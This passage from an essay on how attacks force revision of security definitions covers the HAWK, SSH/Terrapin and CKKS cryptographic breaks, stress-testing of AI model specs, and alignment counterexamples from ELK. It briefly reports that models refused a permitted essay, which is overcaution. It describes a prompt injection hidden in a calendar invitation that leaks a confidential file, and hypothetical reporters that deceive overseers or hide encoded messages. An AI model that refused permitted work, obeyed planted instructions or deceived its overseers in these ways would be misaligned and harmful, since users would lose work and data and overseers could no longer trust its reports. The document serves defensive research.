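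Even if the attempts are perfectly independent, the bound applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as the tested ones. GPT-5 Mini resisted the standard attack in every test case, but this was no evidence of how it would fare against an attacking program that adapts. More attempts of the same kind tighten the bound but don't extend it to other kinds of attack, so after the first few thousand, testers would usually do better to hire somebody with different ideas. Jain and colleagues found that three attacking models pooled together produced up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone.

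### An AI system attacks a signature scheme

HAWK shows how suddenly a new attacker can succeed after a long run of failed attacks. It is a digital signature scheme, in which the holder of a secret key signs messages and anyone can check the signatures with a public key. Its designers, who include researchers at Leiden University, meant it to withstand quantum computers. They submitted it to a competition in which NIST, the US standards agency, openly asked for attacks. Liu (2025), in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, encouraged readers of NIST's mailing list to attack the candidates and look for errors in their specifications and proofs. In May 2026, NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) listed HAWK among the nine.

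Two months later, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a much faster way to recover HAWK's secret key. Experts had reviewed the scheme for two years. The company's model Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The one researcher who worked with it had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Several copies of the model worked in parallel. One copy dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work.

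The attack exploits a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure that HAWK uses. For the smallest version, it cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. *Beyond LWE* (2026) gives revised estimates of 2¹⁰⁸ steps for the middle version, down from 2¹⁵⁰, and 2¹⁸² for the largest, down from 2²⁸⁸. Both would still take far too much computation to carry out. Anthropic says that the attack effectively halves the key strength, meaning that users would need keys twice as large for the same security, which would remove much of HAWK's appeal. The designers had known about the attack since June, and they withdrew HAWK on 29 July, the day after publication (*Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families*, 2026).

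The attack broke HAWK, but the definition of a secure signature didn't change. In the standard game, the attacker obtains signatures on messages of their choice and wins by producing a valid signature on a new message. Anyone who recovers the secret key can do this, so the definition already covered the attack. *Bounding the security of the FALCON signature scheme* (2026) uses the same definition for another scheme, Falcon, and explains why it covers key recovery. The attack doesn't work on Falcon. It also doesn't solve the general mathematical problem behind HAWK, because it depends on the special structure that HAWK's designers chose.

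HAWK failed because one of its assumptions was wrong, and reviewers had already identified that assumption as the weak point. A message in the forum thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) quotes NIST as saying that a primary challenge for HAWK would be understanding its "relatively novel security assumptions" more completely.

HAWK's specification made other claims that needed their own tests. One was that some extra properties hold even if attackers register public keys of their own choosing. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) showed that this claim is false, because the program that checks HAWK's signatures hardly checks whether a key is valid. This result is unrelated to recovering secret keys.

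People also have to test the attacks. In June, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) published another attack on HAWK, then found a mistake in their calculation of how long it would take. Anyone can check Claude's attack by running it and seeing whether it recovers the right key. Anthropic had more trouble checking a second result, an attack on a weakened version of AES that is faster than earlier ones but still too slow to run. Claude found it in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

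An AI attacker is most useful where a program can confirm success, as with HAWK's keys or a planted secret. Whether something is "harmful" is as hard for an AI to score as for anyone else. But where success is clear, two years of expert review is no longer strong evidence for a specification by itself. The specification's writers should say whether the reviewers used AI, which models they used and how much they spent, and should repeat the test when much better models appear.

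### Stress-testing written specifications

The attack on HAWK only tested whether HAWK met the definition, so it could not have revealed a fault in the definition itself. To test a definition, somebody has to look for bad systems that satisfy it. Alignment theorists do this by having one researcher propose a method and another look for a counterexample. Researchers have begun to automate a related task for written behaviour specifications, which is finding cases where the rules conflict or no rule applies.

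In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs of values and had language models write requests that force a choice between the two. In one example, a user asks for a board-meeting paragraph that promises, without caveats, a 50% saving from moving to cloud computing. The final set contained more than 300,000 distinct scenarios.

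Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. Another model scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value, and the spread of the scores measured disagreement. The models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios.

Models from different companies may disagree only because the companies want different things, so Zhang and colleagues also looked at five OpenAI models that are all supposed to follow OpenAI's published Model Spec. Three language models judged whether each answer complied. They flagged all five answers as violations or as unclear in 0.7% of the scenarios where the five models disagreed least, and in 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. If five models give quite different answers and none complies, there may be no compliant answer.

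The flagged cases included real contradictions. Under OpenAI's rules, models should assume users have good intentions and also avoid giving out dangerous information. For some requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, refusing breaks the first rule and answering breaks the second.

Other cases exposed gaps in the rules. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested safer forms of protection, and others just refused. The judges passed all five answers, so the rules didn't distinguish a useful answer from a useless one. This case comes closest to the second test, since a chatbot that nobody would want could comply by giving the useless answer.

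The judges often disagreed, and their disagreements could also reveal gaps in the specification. For example, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. One judge accepted it because everything in it was true, while another objected that leaving out two established theories made it inaccurate. The rules on accuracy don't settle whether an omission counts as an inaccuracy, but one more sentence could fix this.

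But the judges' disagreement also makes the numbers less reliable. Any two of them agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. In the scenarios where the models disagreed most, the share with all five answers flagged rises from 9.7% to 49.4% if flagging an answer takes only one judge instead of a majority. The 13-fold increase is decent evidence that disagreement between models points to problems in OpenAI's rules, but neither percentage is a reliable estimate of how often those rules are at fault. The scenarios were also built to be difficult, so they don't show how often ordinary users run into a contradiction.

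The method can miss a fault that all the models share. In one case, all five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the rules put no topic off limits and include a similar example in which the model should comply. The judges found this conflict, but anyone who looked only at disagreement between the models would have missed it. The scenarios also underrepresent serious hazards, because the models that wrote them often refused to write about biological and chemical risks.

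Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Shield*, derive test requests from the rules. Their system, POLARIS, splits each policy into single prohibitions, so that "Do not distribute drugs or firearms" becomes two rules, and translates each into logic. It then links the people, objects and actions in the rules into a network and picks paths that combine several of them. A language model turns each path into a request that a compliant model should refuse. They applied POLARIS to 16 policies from nine AI companies and to the prohibitions in four Chinese regulatory documents.

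The main benefit is that a developer can trace each test back to a clause and see which clauses nobody has tested, which an ordinary list of harmful requests doesn't show. Lu and colleagues also report how much of the existing benchmarks their tests cover, but the result depends heavily on how similar two requests must be to count as a match. For one benchmark, coverage is 9% under the strictest setting and 95% under the loosest. A high count of failures also needs careful interpretation, since a model may break a rule that its own developer never adopted.

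POLARIS assumes the policy is correct, so it tests only whether models comply. If the translation into logic misreads a clause, every test built on that clause contains the same error. POLARIS also can't be relied on to find a rule the writers forgot. Given the email assistant's rule, it would produce requests to send confidential text to outsiders, and the assistant that reveals everything in its own words could refuse them all.

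## Deciding what an attack has shown and rewriting the definition

The attack on HAWK disproved an assumption but left the definition of a secure signature unchanged. Other attacks expose a fault in the definition or in the code, and these need different repairs. If engineers patch their code when the definition is at fault, the next system that meets the definition will probably have the same weakness. Rewriting a definition because of a programming mistake makes the definition more complicated without fixing the mistake.

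### Three questions to ask

1. Did the attack break the property as written? If it caused harm while the property held, the property is wrong, and somebody has to rewrite the definition.
2. Does the attack work against the system exactly as the specification describes it, when the attacker uses only the powers the specification grants? If so, either the proof contains a mistake or an assumption is false.
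3. If the attack works only against the real product, can engineers make the product match its description? If they can, they should fix the code. If no usable product could match, the attacker model is too narrow, and the definition has to change.

The email assistant that paraphrases confidential emails for outsiders is a case of a wrong property, since the rule forbids only sending their text.

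A mistaken proof and a false assumption can be hard to tell apart, because either way a permitted attack defeats a scheme that came with a proof. To find out which is at fault, one can plug the new attack into the reduction. If the resulting program solves the problem assumed to be hard, the assumption was false; otherwise, the proof contains a mistake.

OCB2, an international standard for authenticated encryption, had a 2004 security proof that assumed its blockcipher was secure. In 2018 Inoue and Minematsu forged messages using only permitted queries, without finding any weakness in the blockcipher, so the proof was wrong and the scheme needed replacing. SIKE, a candidate for key exchange designed to resist quantum computers, relied on the assumption that finding a secret map between two elliptic curves is hard. In 2022 Castryck and Decru solved this problem for SIKE's smallest version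 in about an hour on one processor core, so cryptographers had to give up the assumption but could keep the security definition.

Manger's 2001 attack on RSA-OAEP relied on differences in how a server rejected ciphertexts. The fix was to change the code, since programmers can remove such differences if they are careful.

Few AI specifications come with a proof, so an attack that uses only the powers granted to the attacker usually shows that the system fails more often than its stated bound allows. One bad reply is not enough to show this if the specification permits a failure rate of 2%. The third question can be awkward for AI because a specification might assume that an assistant never follows instructions it finds in an email, but nobody knows how to make a language model reliably ignore them. The specification should therefore grant attackers the power to influence the model this way,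 and the developer shouldn't record each case as a separate bug.

### SSH packets that arrive in pieces

The SSH protocol, for example, could not match its description. It sends data in packets, each starting with a four-byte field that gives the packet's length. In the original design, the sender encrypts this field along with the message and adds an authentication tag at the end. SSH used CBC encryption and took the last block of one ciphertext as the initial block of the next, as TLS 1.0 did.

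In February 2002 Wei Dai pointed out that an attacker who can choose messages could tell which of two messages an SSH packet contains. In *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme*, Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2002) proposed several small repairs and proved that the repaired versions protect privacy and integrity even if attackers submit their own ciphertexts. To cover attackers who replay or reorder packets, they also wrote a new definition in which decryption remembers earlier packets.

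In their game, the attacker submits a complete packet and gets back either the message or an error, and all errors look the same. A real server can't work like this because it has to decrypt the length field to find where the packet ends. It therefore has to decrypt the first block and act on it before the tag arrives.

Albrecht, Paterson and Watson (2009), in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*, used this to read parts of messages. The attacker records an encrypted block whose content p* they want to know, and later sends it to the server as the first block of a new packet. To decrypt a CBC block, the server applies the blockcipher in reverse and XORs the result with the preceding ciphertext block. If c₁ came before the recorded block originally and c₂ comes before it now, the server obtains a block p′ such that

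p* = p′ ⊕ c₁ ⊕ c₂

The server reads the first 32 bits of p′ as a packet length, and its behaviour reveals information about that length. The attacker has seen c₁ and c₂, so every bit they learn about p′ gives them a bit of p*.

OpenSSH, the most widely used version of SSH at the time, first checked that the packet length was at most 2¹⁸ bytes, which in practice means the first 14 bits are zero. It then checked that the packet would fill a whole number of blocks. An attacker could tell which check had failed. A random length passes the first check with probability 2⁻¹⁴, or about once in 16,000 attempts, and the attacker then knows 14 bits of the message.

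With AES, a random length passes both checks with probability 2⁻¹⁸, about once in 262,000 attempts. When it does, the server waits for the rest of the packet. The attacker sends one random block at a time until the server rejects the tag, and the amount of data sent reveals all 32 bits. Removing the length checks would have made things worse, because the attack would always succeed, although the attacker would have to send about two gigabytes on average.

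A failed attempt closes the connection, but some programs reconnect automatically and resend the same password. An attacker who times the attempts well would need at most about 16,400 such connections to learn 32 bits. In tests on an unmodified server, Albrecht and colleagues saw the 14-bit attack succeed several times. The 32-bit attack succeeded only after they altered the server to accept more lengths, because successes were otherwise too rare to observe in the time they had.

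One of the repaired versions from 2002 used a fresh random initial block for every packet. If OpenSSH had adopted this version in the obvious way, OpenSSH would have been at least as vulnerable as it already was. Attackers could have chosen the initial block themselves and told two chosen messages apart every time. The 2002 proof didn't cover this attack because its model had no length field. Counter mode, another of the versions proven secure, resisted the new attack.

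### A patch that leaked and a definition nobody could meet

OpenSSH's developers first made the two length checks return the same error, which stopped the 14-bit attack but not the 32-bit one. In version 5.2, a server that found an error in a CBC packet kept reading up to the maximum packet size, computed a tag over that much data, and only then disconnected. The amount of data it read before disconnecting therefore no longer revealed the length. Version 5.2 also gave counter mode priority over CBC.

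Meanwhile, Paterson and Watson (2010), in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, modelled a receiver that stores incoming data until a packet is complete, and proved that SSH in counter mode is secure in this setting. Boldyreva, Degabriele and colleagues (2012), in *Security of Symmetric Encryption in the Presence of Ciphertext Fragmentation*, generalised the idea beyond SSH. They changed the syntax so that decryption takes a fragment of ciphertext, returns whatever plaintext is ready, and can report several different errors. They also defined two other goals of SSH's designers, hiding packet boundaries and resisting some attacks that block the connection.

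*A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites* (Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues, 2016) found problems with both the patch and the definition. A patched server computed one tag if it rejected the length and two if it accepted it, which took about 880 and 1,500 microseconds respectively on a test machine. An attacker who can deliver data fast enough to measure the difference learns 18 bits of a message with probability about 2⁻¹⁹. OpenSSH had contained this leak for seven years.

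The 2012 definition let an attacker win trivially against every scheme, so no scheme could meet it as written. Any proof that one did must have contained a mistake or relied on the definition's intended meaning. Two of the four researchers who found the problem, Degabriele and Paterson, had helped to write the definition. The four researchers repaired it and added a requirement that attackers can't forge even a fragment of a message.

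They then proved that three newer ways of encrypting SSH packets meet the repaired definition: ChaCha20-Poly1305, AES-GCM, and encrypt-then-MAC, which computes the tag from the ciphertext instead of the message. None of the three met all the additional goals from 2012. To write the proofs, they had to turn OpenSSH's code into clear pseudocode, and while doing so they noticed that OpenSSH checked the tag at the wrong point in encrypt-then-MAC.

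### The Terrapin attack

*Terrapin Attack* (Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk, 2023) broke the integrity of ChaCha20-Poly1305 and encrypt-then-MAC in SSH. The client and the server each count the packets they send and receive, and each packet's tag covers its number. If an attacker deletes a packet, the two counts should disagree and the next tag should fail to verify.

But each side starts counting packets during the handshake, before encryption begins, and an attacker can insert a handshake message that the recipient ignores under SSH's rules. Suppose the server gives its first encrypted packet the number 3. The client has counted the inserted message, so it expects number 4. The attacker deletes packet 3, the client accepts packet 4 as the first encrypted packet, and neither side notices.

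An attacker can use this to delete the message in which a server lists its extensions, which turns off an OpenSSH feature that disguises keystroke timing. The damage was worse with AsyncSSH, a library with programming mistakes of its own. An attacker with an account on the same server could make a victim log in to a session the attacker controlled. In an internet-wide scan, Bäumer and colleagues found that 71.6% of SSH servers supported a vulnerable mode.

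The 2016 proofs assumed, as the 2002 definition had, that both counts are zero when encryption starts. This was false for the vulnerable modes. Readers could hardly have noticed, because the paper left out the pseudocode that set the counts. The designers of TLS had already dealt with a similar problem. Cédric Fournet warned them in 2015 about a draft of TLS 1.3, and they went back to resetting the counts.

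The remedy for SSH is an option called strict key exchange. *Finding SSH Strict Key Exchange Violations by State Learning* (2025) explains that it resets the counts to zero whenever new keys come into use and forbids optional messages before that point. Engineers changed the protocol to make the proofs' assumption true. Bäumer and colleagues had contacted 33 vendors, and 28 of them had published patches by February 2024. The option protects a connection only if both the client and the server support it.

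The definition took longer. In *Formally Modeling the Terrapin Attack on SSH*, Schwenk, Bäumer and Brinkmann (2026) wrote a game in which the attacker may set the packet counts before the first encrypted packet. They then asked how much the attacker needs to know about the messages to break integrity.

| How SSH encrypts packets | Attacker sees only ciphertexts | Attacker also knows the messages | Attacker chooses the messages |
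|---|---|---|---|
| AES-GCM | Secure | Secure | Secure |
| CBC with a tag on the message | Secure | Secure | Broken |
| Counter mode with a tag on the message | Secure | Broken | Broken |
| Encrypt-then-MAC | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| ChaCha20-Poly1305 | Broken | Broken | Broken |

In 2023 the first three rows all counted as "not affected". Under the new game, only AES-GCM is secure against all three attackers. The game also led Schwenk and colleagues to a new attack on CBC. It is stricter than practice in one respect, because it counts any change to the message stream as a win, while a real attack on encrypt-then-MAC often produces garbled text that makes the program fail.

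### An encryption scheme that leaked its key through its answers

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Most practical schemes hide a message m by adding a small random error e. In simplified form, a ciphertext is a pair (a, b) with

b = a · s + m + e (mod q)

where s is the secret key. Anyone who knows s can compute b − a · s, which equals m + e. An exact scheme multiplies the message by a large factor before encryption, so that rounding removes the error afterwards. CKKS, a scheme that Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song published in 2017, leaves the error in. Real data usually contains small errors anyway, and skipping the large factor makes long computations much cheaper.

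CKKS has a proof of security in the chosen-plaintext game. Li and Micciancio (2021), in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, showed that it can nevertheless lose its secret key to an attacker who only watches. If the key's owner shares a decrypted result, the attacker knows m + e, and can subtract it from b:

a · s = b − (m + e) (mod q)

The attacker also knows a, so s is the only unknown and the attacker can solve for it with ordinary algebra. The scheme's security depends on keeping the error e secret, because finding s is believed to be hard only while e is unknown. Sharing the result of an exact scheme is safe because rounding has removed the error, and the attacker could have computed the result from the inputs anyway.

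Li and Micciancio tested the attack on the main open-source libraries, including Microsoft's SEAL and IBM's HElib, with parameters meant to give more than 256 bits of security. They ran it 100 times for each setting, and in most settings they recovered the key every time. Each run took between a few seconds and a minute, mostly spent generating the keys and computing on the encrypted data. In their example, hospitals pool encrypted patient records and let investigators request statistics. An investigator could make a legitimate request for an average and use the result to decrypt every record.

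The attack didn't contradict the proof for CKKS, since the attacker in the chosen-plaintext game never sees a decrypted result. In terms of the three questions, the attacker model was too narrow, because the hospitals can't keep results secret from the investigators who asked for them.

### The new definition

Li and Micciancio called their new definition IND-CPA-D. IND-CPA is the usual abbreviation for security in the chosen-plaintext game, and D stands for decryption. The attacker again submits pairs of messages, but can also have any function computed on the resulting ciphertexts. The game records each ciphertext with the results that the left and right messages would give. The attacker can then ask for the decryption of any recorded ciphertext whose left and right results are equal.

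Without this last condition, the attacker could encrypt the pair (0, 1), ask for the decryption, and win against any scheme. The attacker still can't submit ciphertexts they made themselves, so the game describes someone who observes and chooses inputs but doesn't tamper with anything.

An attacker can win this game against CKKS. They submit (0, 0), ask for the decryption, and compute the key from the error in it. They then submit (0, 1) and use the key to decrypt the ciphertext they receive. Canard, Fontaine and colleagues point out in *Relations among new CCA security notions for approximate FHE* that the game must return what the decryption algorithm actually outputs. If it returned the correct result from its own record, the attacker would never see the error and the attack would not work in the game.

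The developers of the affected libraries heard about the attack in October 2020, before it became public. PALISADE's developers released a version that adds random noise to decrypted results, and Li confirmed that the published attack no longer worked on it. However, an attacker who can have the same ciphertext decrypted many times can average the noise away.

In 2022 Li, Micciancio and two colleagues proved that adding enough noise achieves IND-CPA-D, provided the amount reflects the largest error the computation could produce. Noise fitted to the actual error in each ciphertext is not enough. The noise they required reduced precision considerably. Ogilvie substantially lowered the noise required in *IND-CPA-D and KR-D Security With Reduced Noise from the HintLWE Problem* (2025). In many practical settings, giving up as little as two more bits of precision is enough to protect the key.

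### Exact schemes fail too

Li and Micciancio had also proved that the new definition is equivalent to the old one for exact schemes, because the attacker can work out the results alone. PALISADE's developers therefore told their users that the old definition was still safe for exact schemes.

The proof assumes wrong decryptions are so rare that no efficient attacker will see one. Cheon, Choe and colleagues (2024) pointed out that nearly all competitive implementations of exact schemes allowed wrong decryptions more often than the proof assumes, because this made the implementations faster. If the error e grows too large, rounding gives the wrong answer. An attacker who knows the right answer then learns that e has crossed a threshold, and the size of e depends partly on the secret key.

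Cheon and colleagues used such failures to attack all the major exact schemes. They broke the default version of the BFV scheme in the OpenFHE library. They could only simulate the attack on another library, TFHE-rs, because running it took too much computation for ordinary computers. Checri, Sirdey and colleagues also recovered keys from exact schemes in *On the practical CPAD security of “exact” and threshold FHE schemes* (2024).

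Cheon and colleagues call the claim of equivalence erroneous, but acknowledge that the formal proof assumes negligible errors. The theorem was therefore correct, but people misapplied it to libraries that didn't meet this condition. Cheon had a stake in this because he co-invented CKKS, which people had treated as the only scheme with the problem, but the attacks are convincing regardless.

Engineers had treated occasional wrong answers as a quality issue to trade against speed. The same could happen in AI, where the game of Villa and colleagues subtracts ordinary failures before measuring the attacker's success. If an assistant's ordinary mistakes reveal something about its filters or hidden instructions, they can help an attacker and shouldn't be counted only in the baseline.

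### The dispute over applications

The generic definition lets the attacker choose any computation the scheme supports, so developers often need impractically large parameters to meet it. Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues (2024) proposed an application-aware definition, in which developers declare which computations they will run, choose parameters for them, and claim security only for those computations.

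This would change the verdict on some attacks. Another team recovered keys from CKKS in OpenFHE, and Alexandru and colleagues reply that the attackers misused the library, because they chose parameters for one computation and ran another. They concede that the generic definition allows this. Alexandru's coauthors Al Badawi and Polyakov help develop OpenFHE, so they had an interest in the answer. The third coauthor, Micciancio, had co-written the generic definition.

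I find the narrower definition reasonable only where software enforces it.

A hospital analyst who changes a query and forgets to recompute the parameters would break the rules by accident, just like the server whose counter restarts and repeats a nonce. In *Achieving CPAD security for BFV*, Bultel, Checri and colleagues (2025) try to spare users this recomputation with a method that tracks how errors build up during a computation, adds noise, and sets the parameters automatically.

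New attacks have continued to appear. Liu, Wang and Fisch (2025), in *IND-CPA-D of Relaxed Functional Bootstrapping*, recovered keys within ten minutes from a family of faster schemes, even when the probability of wrong decryption was negligible. They proposed a repair that adds almost no overhead. They also argued that IND-CPA-D is too weak for some applications, even against attackers who only observe, and proposed a stronger version.

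In *Impossibility of CPAD security for a class of FHE schemes*, Checri, Clet and colleagues (2026) proved that a broad class of schemes can't meet the generic definition. The class includes the basic forms of BFV, CKKS and most other practical schemes, if users may add ciphertexts without immediately refreshing the error. They also recovered the full key of a CKKS variant that OpenFHE supports, within hours on an ordinary laptop.

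As of 2026, researchers broadly accept that a definition has to cover shared results, but they haven't settled which computations it should let the attacker choose. The impossibility result gives the application-aware side a better argument, since the basic schemes need some restriction or addition to be secure. The application-aware approach depends on good estimates of how often decryption fails. *Concrete Estimation of Correctness and IND-CPA-D Security for FHE* (Ballandras, Orfila and Tap, 2026) uses simulations of rare events to check the probabilities that theory predicts. According to a reply in the OpenFHE forum thread *How to compute the decryption error probability in CKKS*, nobody has yet built a complete tool for estimating the error of some newer CKKS operations.

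### Steps of a sound revision

Suppose the email assistant's specification assumes that outsiders can attack only by writing emails, but someone hides instructions in a calendar invitation and gets the assistant to send out a confidential file. The developer decides that the attacker model was too narrow. Both histories suggest how to rewrite it.

The first step is to reproduce the attack in the new game, which has to contain whatever the attack used, such as packets that arrive in pieces or the error in a decrypted number. In the assistant's game, the attacker must be able to write invitations. If the attack depended on how the calendar software passes text to the model, the game must also run the real software.

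Next, the writers should show that the old system loses the new game, because a game can include the right power and still exclude the attack by accident, for example through an overly broad rule against trivial wins. A short calculation shows this for CKKS. For an AI system, testers have to run the attack enough times to show that its success rate exceeds the bound.

At least one useful system must also meet the revised definition. Paterson and Watson could point to counter mode, which SSH already supported, as an example. The 2012 definition failed this test because no scheme could meet it. Li and Micciancio left open the problem of finding an efficient version of CKKS that provably met their definition, and a proof followed a year later. An assistant that ignores all invitations would be secure under the new definition, but nobody could use it to manage a calendar, so the developer needs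 to report how many ordinary tasks the system that meets the definition completes.

The writers should then relate the new definition to the old one. If every system that meets the new definition also meets the old one, users lose nothing by switching. It also helps to know under what condition the two are equivalent, because people whose systems meet that condition needn't change anything. The writers must state the condition prominently, as the trouble with exact schemes shows.

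Small differences between versions of a definition can change whether a scheme counts as secure. Li and Micciancio proved that for any number of decrypted results from two upwards, some approximate scheme is secure if the attacker sees that many and insecure if they see one more. Canard and colleagues proved that a scheme can be secure when the attacker gets one pair of messages to tell apart, but insecure when they get many. For schemes that always decrypt correctly, these versions are all equivalent. An AI developer can't count on such equivalences, so testing a system with one invitation gives little evidence about how it would handle an attacker who sends twenty.

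Finally, the writers should invite attacks on the definition as well as on the systems said to meet it. The fault in the 2012 definition emerged when some of its authors tried to use it for new proofs. People who attempt a proof or write an automated test for an AI system have to read every clause, and they should publish whatever the definition left them to fill in. If the 2016 paper had printed the line that set the packet counts to zero, somebody might have compared it with a real SSH connection before 2023.

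### Whether to patch or redefine

Patches arrive much sooner than revised definitions. OpenSSH's developers changed its error handling soon after they learned of the 2009 attack, while the first suitable model appeared in 2010 and a correct general one in 2016. Most vendors patched Terrapin within months, but its formal model took almost three years. PALISADE's users had a patch before the attack on CKKS was public. It would have been irresponsible to leave these systems exposed while theorists worked on definitions.

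A patch written without a model tends to close only the leak that somebody has already used. OpenSSH 5.2 closed the leak through the amount of data but left the one through timing. Albrecht and colleagues asked in 2009, "how do we know that making a change does fix the security of SSH?" A definition gives engineers something to check a change against. The 2026 model of Terrapin also revealed weaknesses in modes that had needed no patch.

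Rewriting the definition has a mixed record too. Two of the three modes proved secure in 2016 were vulnerable to Terrapin in 2023. Both had entered SSH after the 2009 attack as alternatives to the older modes. The 2016 proofs were correct about fragments but relied on a false assumption about the counts. Terrapin did not affect the older counter mode, which computes its tag on the message.

Stopping the use of CBC worked best against the 2009 attack. Dropbear, a small version of SSH common in routers, made counter mode its default in November 2008 and never patched CBC. In the 2016 team's first scan, about 886,000 Dropbear servers were still vulnerable, nearly all running versions older than the change. Dropbear's developers didn't need the new definition to make this choice, though the later proof gave them a good reason to keep it.

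Patching and redefining are therefore best used together. A developer should patch at once and write down what the patch assumes, for example that attackers can't measure a difference of 600 microseconds. Somebody can then test that assumption while others work on the definition. Redefining becomes urgent when no usable product could match the current description, when a second attack gets around the patch, or when other systems rely on the same definition.

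AI developers often respond to reported attacks by training the model on them or adding a filter. For the calendar attack, the developer could block the phrases the attacker used, which would be sensible for the first day. But the next attacker can use other phrases or put them in a shared document. A specification that assumes the attacker can write any text that comes from outside the company covers all of these attacks, so testers can try shared documents before an attacker does.

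## Revising proposals by counterexample in alignment theory

Anyone can test an email assistant by sending it a hostile calendar invitation, but alignment theorists worry more about future AI systems that understand their situation better than the people who train them. The theorists want safe methods before anyone builds such a system, so they have to invent the attacks. One researcher proposes a method, another describes a case in which the method meets its stated conditions and still fails its purpose, and the first researcher changes the method or the conditions. This process can go on for a long time, and researchers disagree about which invented cases should count.

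### The vault and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes this exchange as a game between a builder and a breaker. Its main example is a vault that protects a diamond.

An AI system operates the vault's locks and other devices in ways too complicated for the owners to follow. One part of it, the predictor, takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People rate the predicted video, and the system carries out a plan whose video they like. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, could get a high rating. But to predict the video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, and the problem is how to get that information out of the predictor.

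The builder's first proposal, the baseline, adds a reporter that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers train the reporter on cases so simple that people are sure of the answer, and hope it also answers honestly in harder cases.

The breaker replies with a test case. Suppose the predictor and the human labellers both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities, but use different variables. The builder wants a reporter that translates the predictor's variables into human ones. But a reporter that predicts what a person would conclude from the video, and gives that answer, would do just as well in training. Christiano and colleagues call the first reporter the direct translator and the second the human simulator. People are always right in the training cases, so the two reporters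 give identical answers there. They differ only when the video fools people, which is when the owners need an honest reporter. If a labeller does make a mistake in training, training favours the human simulator, because it copies the mistake.

The breaker only has to show that nothing in the proposal prevents training from producing the human simulator, not that training would produce it. The Bayes nets don't have to be realistic either. Christiano and colleagues accept that real models are messier, but see no reason why a sound method would fail just because the predictor is simple.

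The builder then tries better training data. One person operates the vault, tries to fool a second person who is watching, and labels the result. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws and the operator exploits one of them. The observer checks for three others, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates this observer now gets the answer wrong in training. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter does well in training but still fails if the AI system exploits physics that no human knows.

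Next, the builder has AI assistants teach people whatever they don't understand. The breaker points out that assistants able to explain everything the predictor has learned might take far more computation to train than the predictor did. This defeats the proposal because the builder had promised a method that adds only a little to the computation needed for training. Finally, the builder has a computer search for the model of the world that would best let people predict the video, and people then reason with that model. In the worst case, the best model has no variable for "diamond" or "robber", so the people using it can't label anything.

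Each counterexample removed a different assumption: that only honest answers fit the labels, that a reporter can't reason better than the people it imitates, that explaining knowledge is about as hard as acquiring it, and that a better model keeps familiar concepts. The requirement that the reporter reveal what the predictor represents never changed.

### A prize for surviving the known counterexamples

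In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new proposals. It received 197, awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and gave 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. ARC's *ELK prize results* sorts the main families of proposals, which cover about 90% of the submissions, by the counterexample that defeats them. The table shows five of these families.

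| Proposal | Counterexample | Best award |
|---|---|---|
| Reward reporters whose answers vary more | The reporter picks at random among the worlds that fit the video | Honourable mention |
| Penalise reporters whose workings help to predict human beliefs | A human simulator with scrambled workings | Honourable mention |
| Reward reporters whose answers help another AI system | The reporter hides a code in what it says about things nobody can check | Prize |
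| Require similar answers about similar situations | The predictor stores facts as sentences, where adding "not" reverses the meaning | Prize |
| Train a series of reporters for ever stronger predictors | The predictor starts to represent the world in a new way, and the reporter adds a human simulator for that part | Prize |

ARC gave a prize to any proposal that survived every counterexample published by then, so a prize didn't mean that the proposal worked. ARC also described new counterexamples to the winning families of proposals. Sorting proposals by counterexample gives the next builder a short list of known failures to check a new idea against. Such a list could have helped many entrants, since most submissions explored approaches that ARC had already considered.

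The organisers also had to decide how much they could assume in a counterexample. In the third row, a reporter could hide its code in the wording of its answers. The organisers thought this would nearly always be possible, so proposals that failed this way got only an honourable mention. Better proposals restricted the wording and required the answers to be consistent with each other. To defeat those, the organisers had to suppose that the reporter could efficiently encode information in a consistent story about unseen parts of the world. They considered this a substantial extra assumption, so they awarded these proposals prizes. They admit that many of these decisions were judgement calls and that their standards shifted slightly during the contest.

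### Debate and its theorems

Research on debate has come much closer to a cryptographic specification, with fixed rules, stated powers and theorems. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge. Each system gives an answer, the two take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. In one example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice says the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge can settle that last point without comparing every possible destination. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question.

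To find out how much a judge could learn in principle, they replaced the person with a fast (polynomial-time) program H. The answer to a question q is then "yes" if Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, Alice has another statement, and so on until H accepts:

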